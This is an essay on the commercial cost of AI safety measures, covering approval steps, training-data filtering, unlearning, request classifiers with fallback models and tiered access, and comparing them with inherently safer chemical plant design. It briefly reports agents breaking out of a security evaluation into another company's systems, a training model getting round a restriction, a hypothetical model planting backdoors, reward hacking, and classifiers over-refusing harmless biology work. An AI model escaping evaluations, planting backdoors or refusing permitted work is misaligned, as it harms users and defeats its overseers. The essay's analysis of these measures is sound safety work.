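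Human approval also takes time. Suppose an agent that takes 40 minutes for an office task, as Astra did in OpenAI's simulation, stops three times to ask permission and waits 10 minutes for each answer. The task now takes 70 minutes, only 5 fewer than Sol's 75. The wait is longer if the person is asleep, and the person's attention costs money too. A developer can require approval only for steps that are hard to undo, but the agent must then recognise those steps, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short at this.

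In 2024, a reader of Berg and colleagues' post proposed a less demanding substitute, in which the agent would review the likely consequences of each important action before taking it. The same review can catch both ineffective and harmful steps, so using it for safety takes almost no extra work once a developer has built it for performance. But checking for harm as well as mistakes takes slightly longer, so the reader expected a small positive tax at run time.

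### The failures that customers notice

Control measures seem most likely to pay for themselves when they prevent failures that customers would eventually notice. Customers notice invented results, lost data and an agent that a stranger has taken over, so fixing graders and training agents to ignore injected instructions probably return more than they cost. Keeping an agent within its scope also pays for itself on balance, though it makes the agent somewhat less persistent. Monitorability, monitoring and alignment pretraining guard mainly against failures that customers can't see, and their measured costs are above zero.

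Another reader illustrated a positive tax with two models. One sometimes writes professional code with a deliberate backdoor, and the other writes amateurish code that is always safe. A customer who tests only whether the code works will choose the first. Developers can reveal hidden failures by allowing outside evaluations, but customers can't yet rely on these too heavily. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on Sol before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

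Hidden failures sometimes become expensive for the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes the safeguards then protecting its commercial products would have prevented the incident. OpenAI had therefore already paid to build the protection, but evidently was not using it in an evaluation that no customer could see.

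## What does it cost to limit what a model can do?

Limits on what a model can do are harder to sell than better control, because each one removes an ability that someone may want. Knowledge of virology can help a researcher develop a vaccine or a criminal design a pathogen. Skill at finding flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them. A developer that removes either ability removes it for everyone, unless the developer can tell its customers apart.

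Developers can limit a model at four stages. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, make a trained model forget it (unlearning), screen requests and answers while people use the model, or give the full model only to approved customers. Filtering the training data is the hardest limit for an attacker to undo, but it leaves the developer least able to make exceptions. Restricted release allows exceptions, but the developer has to check who its customers are.

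### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. A program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged those with two or more. The strictest version removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the documents used in pretraining. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those it classified as ordinary biology. This cut the share removed from that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

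Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training took, so the development tax was small. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge useful for biological weapons. On a version where a model must judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not measurably drop. They also stayed largely ignorant after further training on about 300 million words and word fragments of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

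Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin over chance by a third. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. The result is weak evidence about leading models, because this one knew little about the subject to begin with and kept most of what it knew. Chen and colleagues could have filtered more strictly, but they found that ordinary chemistry and biology suffered first when the filter was too aggressive.

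Cost also limited how good the filter could be. The most accurate classifier Chen and colleagues tested used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run over the whole training set, so they used a much smaller model. Adding Sonnet as a second check gave worse results than the small model alone. They suspected this was because the artificial documents they had used to compare the classifiers did not resemble real training text.

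### The ability that the tests leave out

Both studies report that filtering did not reduce general capability. But a model's score on a test of general capability can barely change even if the model loses everything it knew about one subject. MMLU, the usual test of broad knowledge, covers 57 subjects, including virology. If a model's virology score fell from 60% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, its overall average would drop by 35 ÷ 57, or about 0.6 points, which most readers would take for noise.

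O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into 53 subjects outside biology and two inside it, high-school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. This was a sensible way to check whether the filter had damaged anything it was not meant to affect, but the scores don't show how the filter affects the model's usefulness to a customer who works in virology.

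The best measure of that customer's loss is the fall in the WMDP-Bio score, which the study counts as the gain in safety. One of the test's sample questions asks which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene-therapy researcher needs to know. A model that scores at chance on these questions has lost most of its usefulness to such a researcher, whatever it scores on law or history.

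*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, tested removing individual words and fragments from training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to related subjects. The paper used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, its largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, performed as if it had been trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. This is an impressive safety result, but a company that sells medical assistants would see it as losing its product.

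Filtering can also make the loss harder to notice. When a model refuses a question, the user knows to look elsewhere, but a model that lacks the knowledge may answer anyway and get it wrong. O'Brien and colleagues add that their filters removed a lot of text, which could affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

Filtered models can regain part of the lost ability when they are given the missing information. They answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. The researchers suggest that a company that runs its own model could let trusted users' requests draw on a restricted library, while everyone else gets the model without it. This would lower the tax on approved biologists, but the company would have to build the library and vet its users. Because the models can use information in the prompt, filtering gives little protection against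 someone who already has the right documents.

### Unlearning after training

With unlearning, a developer doesn't have to decide what to remove before an expensive training run begins. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the more durable unlearning methods. Circuit breaking trains the model until dangerous text no longer produces the internal activity it used to, while keeping the activity produced by harmless text steady. Its effects on general capability scores were minor and about the same as those of filtering. It suppressed answers to multiple-choice questions slightly better than filtering did, but did slightly worse when the model had to judge each answer separately.

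However, circuit breaking quickly wore off with further training on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. Companies routinely train models on their own documents, so a customer could undo the safeguard by accident. The alignment tax of unlearning is therefore low partly because unlearning removes so little. Unlearning makes more sense for a developer who keeps the model on its own computers and controls any further training.

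Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method that tries to combine the strengths of both approaches. Filtering produces a model with one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants one version for vetted biosecurity laboratories and another for the public has to train two models. Anthropic calls that cost prohibitive for the largest models. GRAM gives the model a separate group of artificial neurons for each dangerous subject. When training reaches a virology text, the model can use everything it has learned so far to process it, but training updates only the virology group. The developer can later delete that group or leave it in place.

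With four such subjects, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. In trials on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group removed the ability about as well as filtering did, without hurting general performance. An unlearning method in the same experiments only suppressed the knowledge, and a little further training brought it back.

AE Studio, whose staff made the case for a negative alignment tax, did this research with Anthropic. If GRAM works at full scale, the tax would still be positive, but it would fall only on customers whom the developer does not trust with the subject. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and says it may never do so. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did useful work. Some dangerous abilities may also be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate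 them.

### Screening requests and answers

Most companies that sell access to a model leave its knowledge in place and put classifiers around it. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to read each request and another to read the answer. In Anthropic's own evaluation, which *Exstill* (2026) summarises, the classifiers cut the share of artificial jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

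The first version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer each request, which is high by Leike's standard that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, including Leike, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that this extra computing had limited how practical the first version was to use. They then reduced it in stages.

| System | Computing, as % of the original design's | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
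|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038 |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe first, expensive classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The probe in the last row is a small calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier that needs more compute. If the original design added 23.7%, the final one adds about 0.035 × 23.7, or 0.8%, close to Anthropic's own figure of about 1%.

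The improvement in refusals is less certain. On the real traffic in the table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for the first version, which would be a fall of almost 90%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, about 19 extra in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic said it was not statistically significant. The final system also refuses more often than the one before it, so part of the reduction in computing came with more refusals for users.

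A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals may be justified. But this average doesn't show how unevenly refusals are spread across users. Suppose biologists send 1% of all requests and receive all the refusals. The classifiers then block 5% of biologists' requests and no one else's. A laboratory that has to rephrase or abandon one question in 20 might well choose another product.

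*BioFirewall* (2026) had models judge whether biological sequences were dangerous, and some refused even harmless sequences at a high rate. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused a similar share of the toxins, 76.4%, but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. How much a safeguard hinders legitimate users therefore depends heavily on how well it can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. Screening sequences is also safety work in itself, which the refusals prevented.

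### What "with fallback" changes

Instead of refusing a request, a developer can pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with the same parameters and extra classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went automatically to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Companies that connected their software directly to the model got a refusal unless they had turned this fallback on.

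How often customers got the weaker model depended on their work. Anthropic said fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, found it on 2% of the office tasks in its GDPval-AA test. The figure was about 8% on its broader Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder, and 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, gives 42% for the FrontierBench benchmark, on which the classifiers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never intervened. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions.

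| Setting | Share that triggered Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|
| Office tasks | 2% |
| Average over all sessions | Under 5% |
| Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| FrontierBench | 42% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic said that Fable 5 scored much like Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not trigger and much like Opus 4.8 where they did. This gives a simple estimate of the performance tax. If *s* is the share of tasks that trigger the classifiers, *M* the score of the unrestricted model and *O* the score of the fallback model, then

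$$\text{tax} = s\,(M - O)$$

Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only a few points on the Intelligence Index. If Mythos 5 would have beaten Opus 4.8 by 4 points, sending 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8 lowered the score by 0.08 × 4, or about 0.3 points. This estimate assumes that the gap between the models is about the same on flagged tasks as on others. For a customer whose every request concerns computer intrusion, *s* is close to 1, so the tax is nearly the whole difference between the two models.

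Published scores can therefore differ widely depending on how testers treat a flagged request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave nearly the same score, 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the model scored 93.18% with fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th.

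The 37.6-point gap between the two GPQA scores comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5's classifiers had blocked them. About 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 therefore came from the older model. Customers who only want the right answer lose little when fallback is on, since Opus 4.8 is good at these questions, but they lose more than a third of the answers if they have not turned it on.

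The weaker model was a poorer substitute on longer work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two sets of tasks differed, so difficulty may partly explain the gap. But Fable 5 scored 22.0% overall, below the 24.0% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though the two were close on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone.

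Fallback also has drawbacks that no score includes. The Decoder notes that rerouted requests still count towards the bill, so customers pay something for requests their chosen model did not answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so users had to search the log to find out which model had answered.

### One model at two levels of access

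Anthropic released its next pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026 with identical parameters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1, the public version, as having safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, in which some of those safeguards are looser. Because the two share parameters, the difference in what they can do directly measures how much the extra safeguards limit the public version.

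Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is so capable at cyberattacks, and says its classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. The classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, a less dangerous model. Anthropic did narrow the restriction in one useful way, by letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

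The limit matters a great deal to security firms because Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. At launch, an Anthropic programme gave verified life scientists looser biology safeguards, but verified security professionals had to wait for equivalent access, which the company promised "in the near future". Until they got it, the limit was a time-to-deployment tax on the professionals the exemption was meant to help.

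An exemption also helps only those who ask for it in time. After Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, it seems to have tried to respond using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the reports. He was surprised that it had not applied for the verification programme that would have let it do more with Claude, and he blamed the company. But a company under attack is in a poor position to apply, and one that has never been attacked may see no reason to.

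Anthropic recovers some of the lost sales through Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. It is available to all Enterprise customers, who get much of the benefit of the restricted ability but can't use it on other people's software. This approach works only for tasks that a developer can build into a product in advance.

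### What the market shows

The clearest case of customers seeming to avoid a model because of its limits is still Leike's example of DALL·E 2 and its less restricted rivals. He called it only a correlation, and one rival, Stable Diffusion, was also free to download. His reasoning in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is more useful than the example. He argues that a performance tax on one capability drives away the customers who care about that capability, so the loss depends on how many of them there are and whether a rival will serve them.

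In 2026 the leading companies all restricted what their models can do, which makes the loss harder to see. OpenAI limits which cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra ordinary customers can use, and Anthropic limits Fable 5.1. In September the two models tied for first place on the Intelligence Index, with 53 points each, according to Artificial Analysis. The limits evidently did not keep either model from the top of a general ranking. But the index measures broadly useful work, so it would not show the loss to a security company that could use neither model for its main task.

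Such a company might switch to an open model, whose published parameters let it run the model without anyone else's classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues, citing estimates from 2024, put open models six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. A developer that restricts its model therefore loses only the customers for whom the open model is better than what the restricted one still offers. Falling back to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing keeps more of them, because the open model then has to be better than Opus 4.8.

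Fable 5's early results are consistent with a small tax in the mass market. Artificial Analysis reported in June that it entered the Intelligence Index in first place, with fallback, about 5 points ahead of any other company's model. Anthropic's own Opus 5 later took the lead, scoring 51 to Fable 5's 50 in September. Artificial Analysis had found in July that Opus 5 was also cheaper, at $2.03 per index task against $2.75. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Opus 5 does not pass biology questions to a weaker model, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. Opus 5 came later and had other improvements, so the comparison can't show that fewer restrictions caused its success, but it does show that a less dangerous model with fewer classifiers can match a more dangerous one that needs them.

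These rankings show only what a customer could have bought, not sales. Anthropic and OpenAI would know how many customers left after a refusal.

### When a limit could repay its cost

The best argument that limits repay their cost is that some models could not go on general sale without them. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend critical software, while anyone could use Fable 5, and the two differed mainly in their safeguards. Suppose the unrestricted model would have earned $100 million a month on general sale, Fable 5 earns $95 million, and a release to vetted partners alone would earn $10 million. The safeguards then carry a tax of $5 million a month compared with an unrestricted release, but they bring in $85 million more than the vetted release would, which is a large negative tax.

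The second comparison is the right one for a company that would otherwise hold the model back. There is good evidence that Anthropic would, since it withheld the same parameters from the public without the extra safeguards. But the return depends on that policy, and a rival willing to sell the unrestricted model would have only the $5 million loss. The argument also covers only the classifiers. It does not establish whether the dangerous ability was worth having once the developer has paid to guard it.

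Classifiers do not guarantee that a model stays on sale. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with all its safeguards but had withdrawn it by the time *Claude's Benchmark Problems* appeared.

The argument from liability has much less evidence behind it. If someone used a model to build a weapon or break into a hospital's network, a developer who had taken no precautions would presumably face larger claims than one who had. Developers also have legal duties to manage severe risks. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But the studies of filtering and classifiers measure successful attacks, refusals and computing use, and do not estimate avoided lawsuits, fines or insurance premiums. Savings from avoided accidents are also hard to demonstrate to a finance department.

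Executives who say that safety sells to cautious customers mostly mean reliability and security, which come from better control. A bank that wants a chatbot free of hate speech has less reason to pay extra for one that knows nothing about pathogens, since its customers will rarely ask about them.

Some limits put off the most cautious buyers. Anthropic required every Fable 5 customer to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Some testers withheld their confidential questions for that reason, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation. A hospital or law firm could reasonably withhold its confidential records or decline to use the model.

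## Do chemical plants save money by removing hazards, and does the reasoning carry over?

Classifiers leave a dangerous ability inside the model and check requests for signs that someone is trying to use it. For decades, chemical engineers have also had to choose between guarding a hazard and removing it. A company that stores poisonous gas can surround the tank with alarms, valves and trained staff, or it can find a way to make the same product without storing the gas. In his 1984 book *Cheaper, Safer Plants*, the engineer Trevor Kletz argued for getting rid of the gas. If the title is right, the chemical industry is an older example of safety that pays for itself.

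### Removing a hazard instead of guarding it

Kletz developed his ideas after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974. The plant processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and held a great deal of it because only 6% reacted on each pass through the equipment and the rest had to go through again. According to Lawrence (1996), in *Quantifying Inherent Safety of Chemical Process Routes*, most of the engineers who wrote about such accidents wanted more alarms, automatic shutdowns and fire protection. Kletz wanted plants to hold less of the dangerous material, on the principle that "what you don't have, can't leak".

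Engineers call this approach inherently safer design. They can use a smaller quantity of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, run the process at lower temperatures and pressures, or simplify the equipment. Kletz's everyday example was the staircase, which causes more accidents at home than knives or electrical equipment. Building a bungalow removes the hazard because there are no stairs, whereas a handrail is an add-on safeguard and someone can still fall.

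Customers may lose little when a plant removes a hazard, as the worst accident in the chemical industry's history shows. In 1984 methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from storage at an insecticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed at least 2,000 people. The chemical was an intermediate that the plant used up in making an insecticide called carbaryl, not a product it sold. Chemists already knew how to make carbaryl by combining the same raw materials in a different order, which never produces methyl isocyanate. That route still uses phosgene, another very dangerous chemical, but farmers would have received the same insecticide.

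### Costs over the life of a plant

A safeguard costs money for as long as the hazard remains. Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, describes a vessel that may burst if its contents overheat. The usual design adds a switch that cuts off the heat and a relief system that lets the pressure out. The inherently safer design has walls thick enough to hold the highest pressure the contents could reach. The stronger vessel costs more, but nobody has to install, test or repair the switch and the relief system.

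Suppose, with invented figures, that the thicker walls cost an extra £100,000, while the safeguards cost £60,000 to install and £8,000 a year to maintain for 20 years, or £220,000 in all. The stronger vessel saves £120,000 overall, but most of its savings come years later. For a company that could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, the safeguards' total cost is equivalent to paying about £128,000 today, so it would still choose the stronger vessel. For a company that could earn 20%, the equivalent is about £99,000, so it would buy the safeguards.

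Removing hazards brings other savings. Smaller vessels are cheaper to build, a simpler plant needs fewer operators, and insurers may charge less to cover it. According to Lawrence, testing and maintenance can double the expected cost of safety equipment. The equipment can also add hazards. Edwards (2004) points out in *Are We Too Risk-Averse for Inherent Safety* that a relief valve is one more place where a vessel can leak.

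Kletz described one such sequence, which began with a manhole cover that might leak flammable vapour. Engineers fitted a tall vent to carry the vapour away from passers-by, then a device to stop flames travelling down the vent, then a platform for cleaning the device, and finally handrails for the platform. A better seal on the cover might have made all this unnecessary. Safeguards on AI models can accumulate similarly. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 came with a fallback model for blocked requests. Because the classifiers also stopped legitimate work, verified scientists later got an exemption programme.

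A full comparison must include accidents as well as equipment. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) sets out the expected cost of a technology over its life in a form that amounts to

$$E[C] = C_0 + p\,(C_1 - C_0)$$

Here *C*₀ is the expected cost if no catastrophe happens, *C*₁ the expected cost if one does, and *p* the probability of a catastrophe. An add-on safeguard lowers *p* but raises *C*₀. Removing a hazard can lower both, so it can pay for itself even if the company would never have had an accident. The costs in that paper are costs to society, and even then the technology with the lowest expected cost is not necessarily the safest available.

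### Six routes to the same chemical

In 1993, Edwards and Lawrence of Loughborough University in England published an article on whether a plant's cost and its inherent safety were related. Lawrence's thesis describes the work more fully. He compared six ways of making methyl methacrylate, the raw material for acrylic plastics, using 1988 costs for western European plants that would each produce 50,000 tonnes a year. Some of the costs came from operating plants and others from design studies.

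To measure hazard, he divided each route into its chemical reactions. He gave each reaction points for its most dangerous chemical and for conditions such as high temperature or pressure, then added up the points. Eight experts, including Kletz, then ranked the routes separately, and their rankings closely matched the index.

This first index left out storage. A later version estimated how many deaths the materials in each reaction, purification step and storage tank could cause. This changed the ranking considerably, because the storage tanks would hold hundreds or thousands of tonnes, while most reaction and purification steps would hold one or two tonnes at most. In the table, costs are in German marks, and a higher score means more danger.

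| Route, by starting material or intermediate | First hazard score | Later score, with storage | Cost to build (millions) | Production cost per tonne | Production cost plus 20% return on investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 47 | 62 | 178.1 | 927 | 1,640 |
| Isobutylene | 49 | 100 | 168.7 | 1,078 | 1,753 |
| Ethylene, via methyl propionate | 52 | 143 | 112.8 | 1,074 | 1,525 |
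| Propylene | 67 | 96 | 184.7 | 1,026 | 1,765 |
| Ethylene, via propionaldehyde | 79 | 121 | 176.4 | 1,332 | 2,038 |
| Acetone cyanohydrin | 103 | 180 | 244.7 | 1,433 | 2,412 |

The safest and most dangerous routes fit Kletz's claim. The butyl alcohol route was the safest on both indices and had the lowest production cost. The cyanohydrin route, which uses hydrogen cyanide and needs six reactions, was the most dangerous and the most expensive. Differences in the first hazard score accounted for 82% of the variation in production cost, and for 90% when Lawrence added a 20% return on investment.

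The choice is closer between the safest route, butyl alcohol, and the one that costs least to build, methyl propionate. A butyl alcohol plant costs 65.3 million marks more to build but saves 147 marks a tonne, or 7.35 million marks a year. The extra investment therefore earns about 11% a year and takes nearly nine years to pay back. A company that requires a 20% return would build the methyl propionate plant, which Lawrence's later index ranks as the second most hazardous of the six.

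The overall relationship between hazard and cost is also weaker with the later index. When Lawrence's calculation is repeated with the scores that include storage, hazard accounts for 67% of the variation in production cost, down from 82% with the first index. The share falls from 90% to 42% for production cost with the 20% return, and from 59% to about 8% for building cost. Part of the original relationship came from how Lawrence built the first index. It adds up points over the reactions in a route, and a route with more reactions needs more equipment, so both hazard and cost rise with the number of reactions.

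The cost data may also leave out some of the savings that Kletz had in mind. Lawrence's data had no separate estimate of what each plant would spend on maintaining alarms or on insurance. Maintenance was set at a fixed 4% of the cost of the main equipment, and insurance and property tax together at 1% of the total cost of building the plant. The safest plant was therefore charged about 36 marks a tonne for insurance and tax, and the more hazardous methyl propionate plant 23. If insurers charge less for a safer plant, the safest route had a larger advantage than the table shows.

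Lawrence concluded that six routes did not justify the claim that inherently safer plants are cheaper. His results better support the narrower point that a safer plant can be cheaper to run and still be a poor investment for a company that wants its money back quickly.

### Evidence from companies

Accounts from real plants would be better evidence than an index, but companies rarely publish them. Edwards, who favours inherently safer design, wrote in 2004 that no one had reported a case with figures showing that it had saved money or time. He attributed this to commercial confidentiality and relied instead on a survey and on what people in the industry had told him.

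His sources put equipment for safety, health and environmental protection at 10 to 50% of the cost of building a conventional plant. That range is too wide to settle whether removing hazards saves money. At 10%, removing all of this equipment would offset a rise of about 11% in the cost of everything else, and at 50% it would offset a doubling. The sources also said inherently safer designs could reduce maintenance costs by 10% and downtime by 20%, and typically paid for themselves in less than two years.

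In the most striking example in Edwards's paper, a specialist company quoted a continuous reactor, through which the chemicals flow without stopping, that made three times as much product as a conventional stirred tank. The tank held 65,000 times as much material and alone cost more than twice as much as the entire new plant. A company would choose to advertise a case like this, so it shows that large savings are possible but not how common they are.

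It is also hard to tell how much of such a saving to credit to safety work. Edwards explains that engineers began developing smaller, more intensive equipment to reduce the cost of large plants, and that safety became a further motive later. If a company would have bought the smaller reactor anyway, it gets the added safety at no extra cost, but its purchase is not evidence that safety work pays for itself. RLHF raises the same difficulty, since companies were already tuning models to follow instructions for commercial reasons.

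The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, makes the broader claim that process safety makes companies more profitable, based on a study from 1999 to 2002 cited in *The Business Case for Process Safety*. But process safety includes adding alarms and relief valves as well as removing hazards, so even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that removing hazards is cheaper than adding protections. Ellis, a consultant who wrote guidance on inherent safety for the Energy Institute, accepts that the most inherently safe process will not always be the most attractive economically. *Process Safety Considerations in the Design and Scale-Up of Chemical Looping Processes* gives an example from chemical looping, which uses solid particles to carry oxygen to a fuel. Removing the finest particles makes the process easier to control but more expensive to run.

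### Late changes and moved hazards

Removing a hazard is cheapest before anyone has built anything. Lawrence estimated that changing an early design may take an hour or two in a software package, while changing a piece of equipment at the detailed stage can take weeks or months. Edwards quotes Stanley Grossel, a process designer who often told his managers that a process was hazardous and needed changing. They replied that they had already spent too much time and money on it, and told him to add as many safety measures as necessary. The managers may well have been right about the cost, because Grossel's advice came after the choice of chemistry.

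In an existing plant, the company has already paid for the equipment, so future savings from a safer design have to cover its whole price and the sales lost during the work. Edwards describes a company that made chemicals for other firms and had a fire and a large release of chlorine. Making chlorine on site as needed would have been inherently safer, but the company rebuilt the storage tank because that was the quickest way to reopen and keep its customers.

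Companies do sometimes remove hazards from existing plants. After Bhopal, companies across the industry sharply reduced their storage of toxic chemicals, and Union Carbide, which had operated the plant, set out to reduce or eliminate intermediate storage at its similar sites. Storage was relatively easy to cut because it mainly gave the plants flexibility, and their products did not depend on it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) argues that inherently safer design applies at every stage of a plant's life, though it agrees that changes cost least at the beginning.

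Choosing a model's training data is like choosing a plant's chemical route, because a developer who wants to reverse the decision may have to train the model again. But developers replace models far more often than chemical companies replace plants. A developer who doesn't filter one model's training data can filter the next model's, and can reuse the filter after that. However, each model has less time to earn back the cost of removing the hazard.

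A hazard may also move instead of disappearing. When the owners rebuilt Flixborough, they replaced the dangerous cyclohexane process with one that started from phenol. Making phenol involves a reaction that Lawrence considered just as hazardous, so the danger had moved to the plants that made the phenol. Refrigerator manufacturers similarly replaced ammonia and flammable gases with chlorofluorocarbons, which don't burn and are not very toxic but turned out to damage the environment. By 2004 the industry was moving back to propane and ammonia.

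An AI developer's savings can overstate the overall benefit for the same reason. If Anthropic removes a model's knowledge of viruses and a customer switches to an open model that still has it, Anthropic no longer needs to guard that knowledge, but the customer now uses a model that nobody screens. A filtered model can also recover some of the missing ability when a user gives it the right documents, so part of the hazard moves from the model to those documents.

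### Is the hazard part of what customers buy?

People buy propane for stoves because it burns, but in a refrigerator its flammability is a nuisance, and a manufacturer could replace it with any safer gas that cools as well. Hendershot writes in *A New Spin on Safety* that companies can avoid such intrinsic hazards only by changing the material or the conditions in which they use it. Whether the change reduces sales depends on whether customers were paying for the property that made the material dangerous.

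Kletz compares two plants that sell the same product. Their income is the same, so the company only has to compare their costs. This reasoning works for the methyl isocyanate at Bhopal and the cyclohexane recirculated at Flixborough, but not when removing the hazard changes what the company can sell.

Some hazards in AI are incidental to the product, as an intermediate chemical is. Customers don't want a model that cheats on its tests, so repairing a faulty grader removes a hazard without removing anything they value. A bank's chatbot could do without knowledge of virology. An agent that books meeting rooms doesn't need the company's payroll passwords, and it can't reveal passwords it has never had. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly cut off internet access for the models it was training after one of them got round a restriction. This costs little if the training tasks don't need the internet.

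Dual-use capabilities are more like the propane in the stove. Filtering out a model's skill at finding software flaws would make it safer but worse at the job that a security company buys it for. This is a problem for a developer that sells one general-purpose model to both the bank and the security company, because the same knowledge is incidental to the bank's use and essential to the security company's. GRAM, which stores knowledge of each dangerous subject in a removable part of the network, would let the developer sell them different versions, if it works on large models.

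A second difference is that making a reactor more efficient often makes it safer, while making an AI model more capable usually makes it more dangerous if misused. The danger at Flixborough came partly from inefficiency. Most of the flammable liquid had failed to react, so a better reaction would have reduced both the danger and the waste. In AI models, dangerous knowledge tends to increase with general ability, as Ren and colleagues found when they compared 26 chat models. Reward hacking is closer to the chemical case, because training that rewards cheating also wastes computing.

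Even a useful hazard can sometimes be reduced. Nitroglycerine is valuable because it explodes, and until the 1950s manufacturers made it in one-tonne batches. An operator watched the temperature for signs of a runaway reaction, sitting on a one-legged stool so that he would not fall asleep. A redesigned reactor held one kilogram instead of a thousand and mixed the ingredients so well that the reaction took 2 minutes instead of 120. But reducing a hazard does not remove it. *Value Conflicts in Designing for Safety* notes that small-scale processes using hydrogen cyanide have less of the poison present at any moment, but a worker could still receive a lethal dose.

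When a dangerous AI ability is also useful, developers can reduce the hazard by limiting how many people have access to it. Anthropic, for example, sells the less restricted Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. This is weaker than the nitroglycerine redesign because the public version still has the dangerous ability, as if the company had kept the full tonne of explosive in the reactor and only locked the door.

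Sometimes customers want a result and do not care what produces it. Contra Costa County in California requires certain hazardous sites to use inherently safer systems unless they can show that this would be impractically expensive. According to early reports that Edwards cites, some sites stopped storing chlorine for water treatment, and either made it on the spot or used ozone or ultraviolet light. Chlorine was useful for killing microbes, but the sites needed clean water, not stored chlorine. Anthropic partly follows the same reasoning with Claude Security, which sells companies repairs to their own code without giving them general use of the model's hacking skill, although that skill still exists on Anthropic's computers.

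### When removal pays

Comparing two AI models therefore needs a term for income that the comparison of two chemical plants could leave out. Removing a hazard pays the developer if

$$\Delta S + \Delta L > K + \Delta R$$

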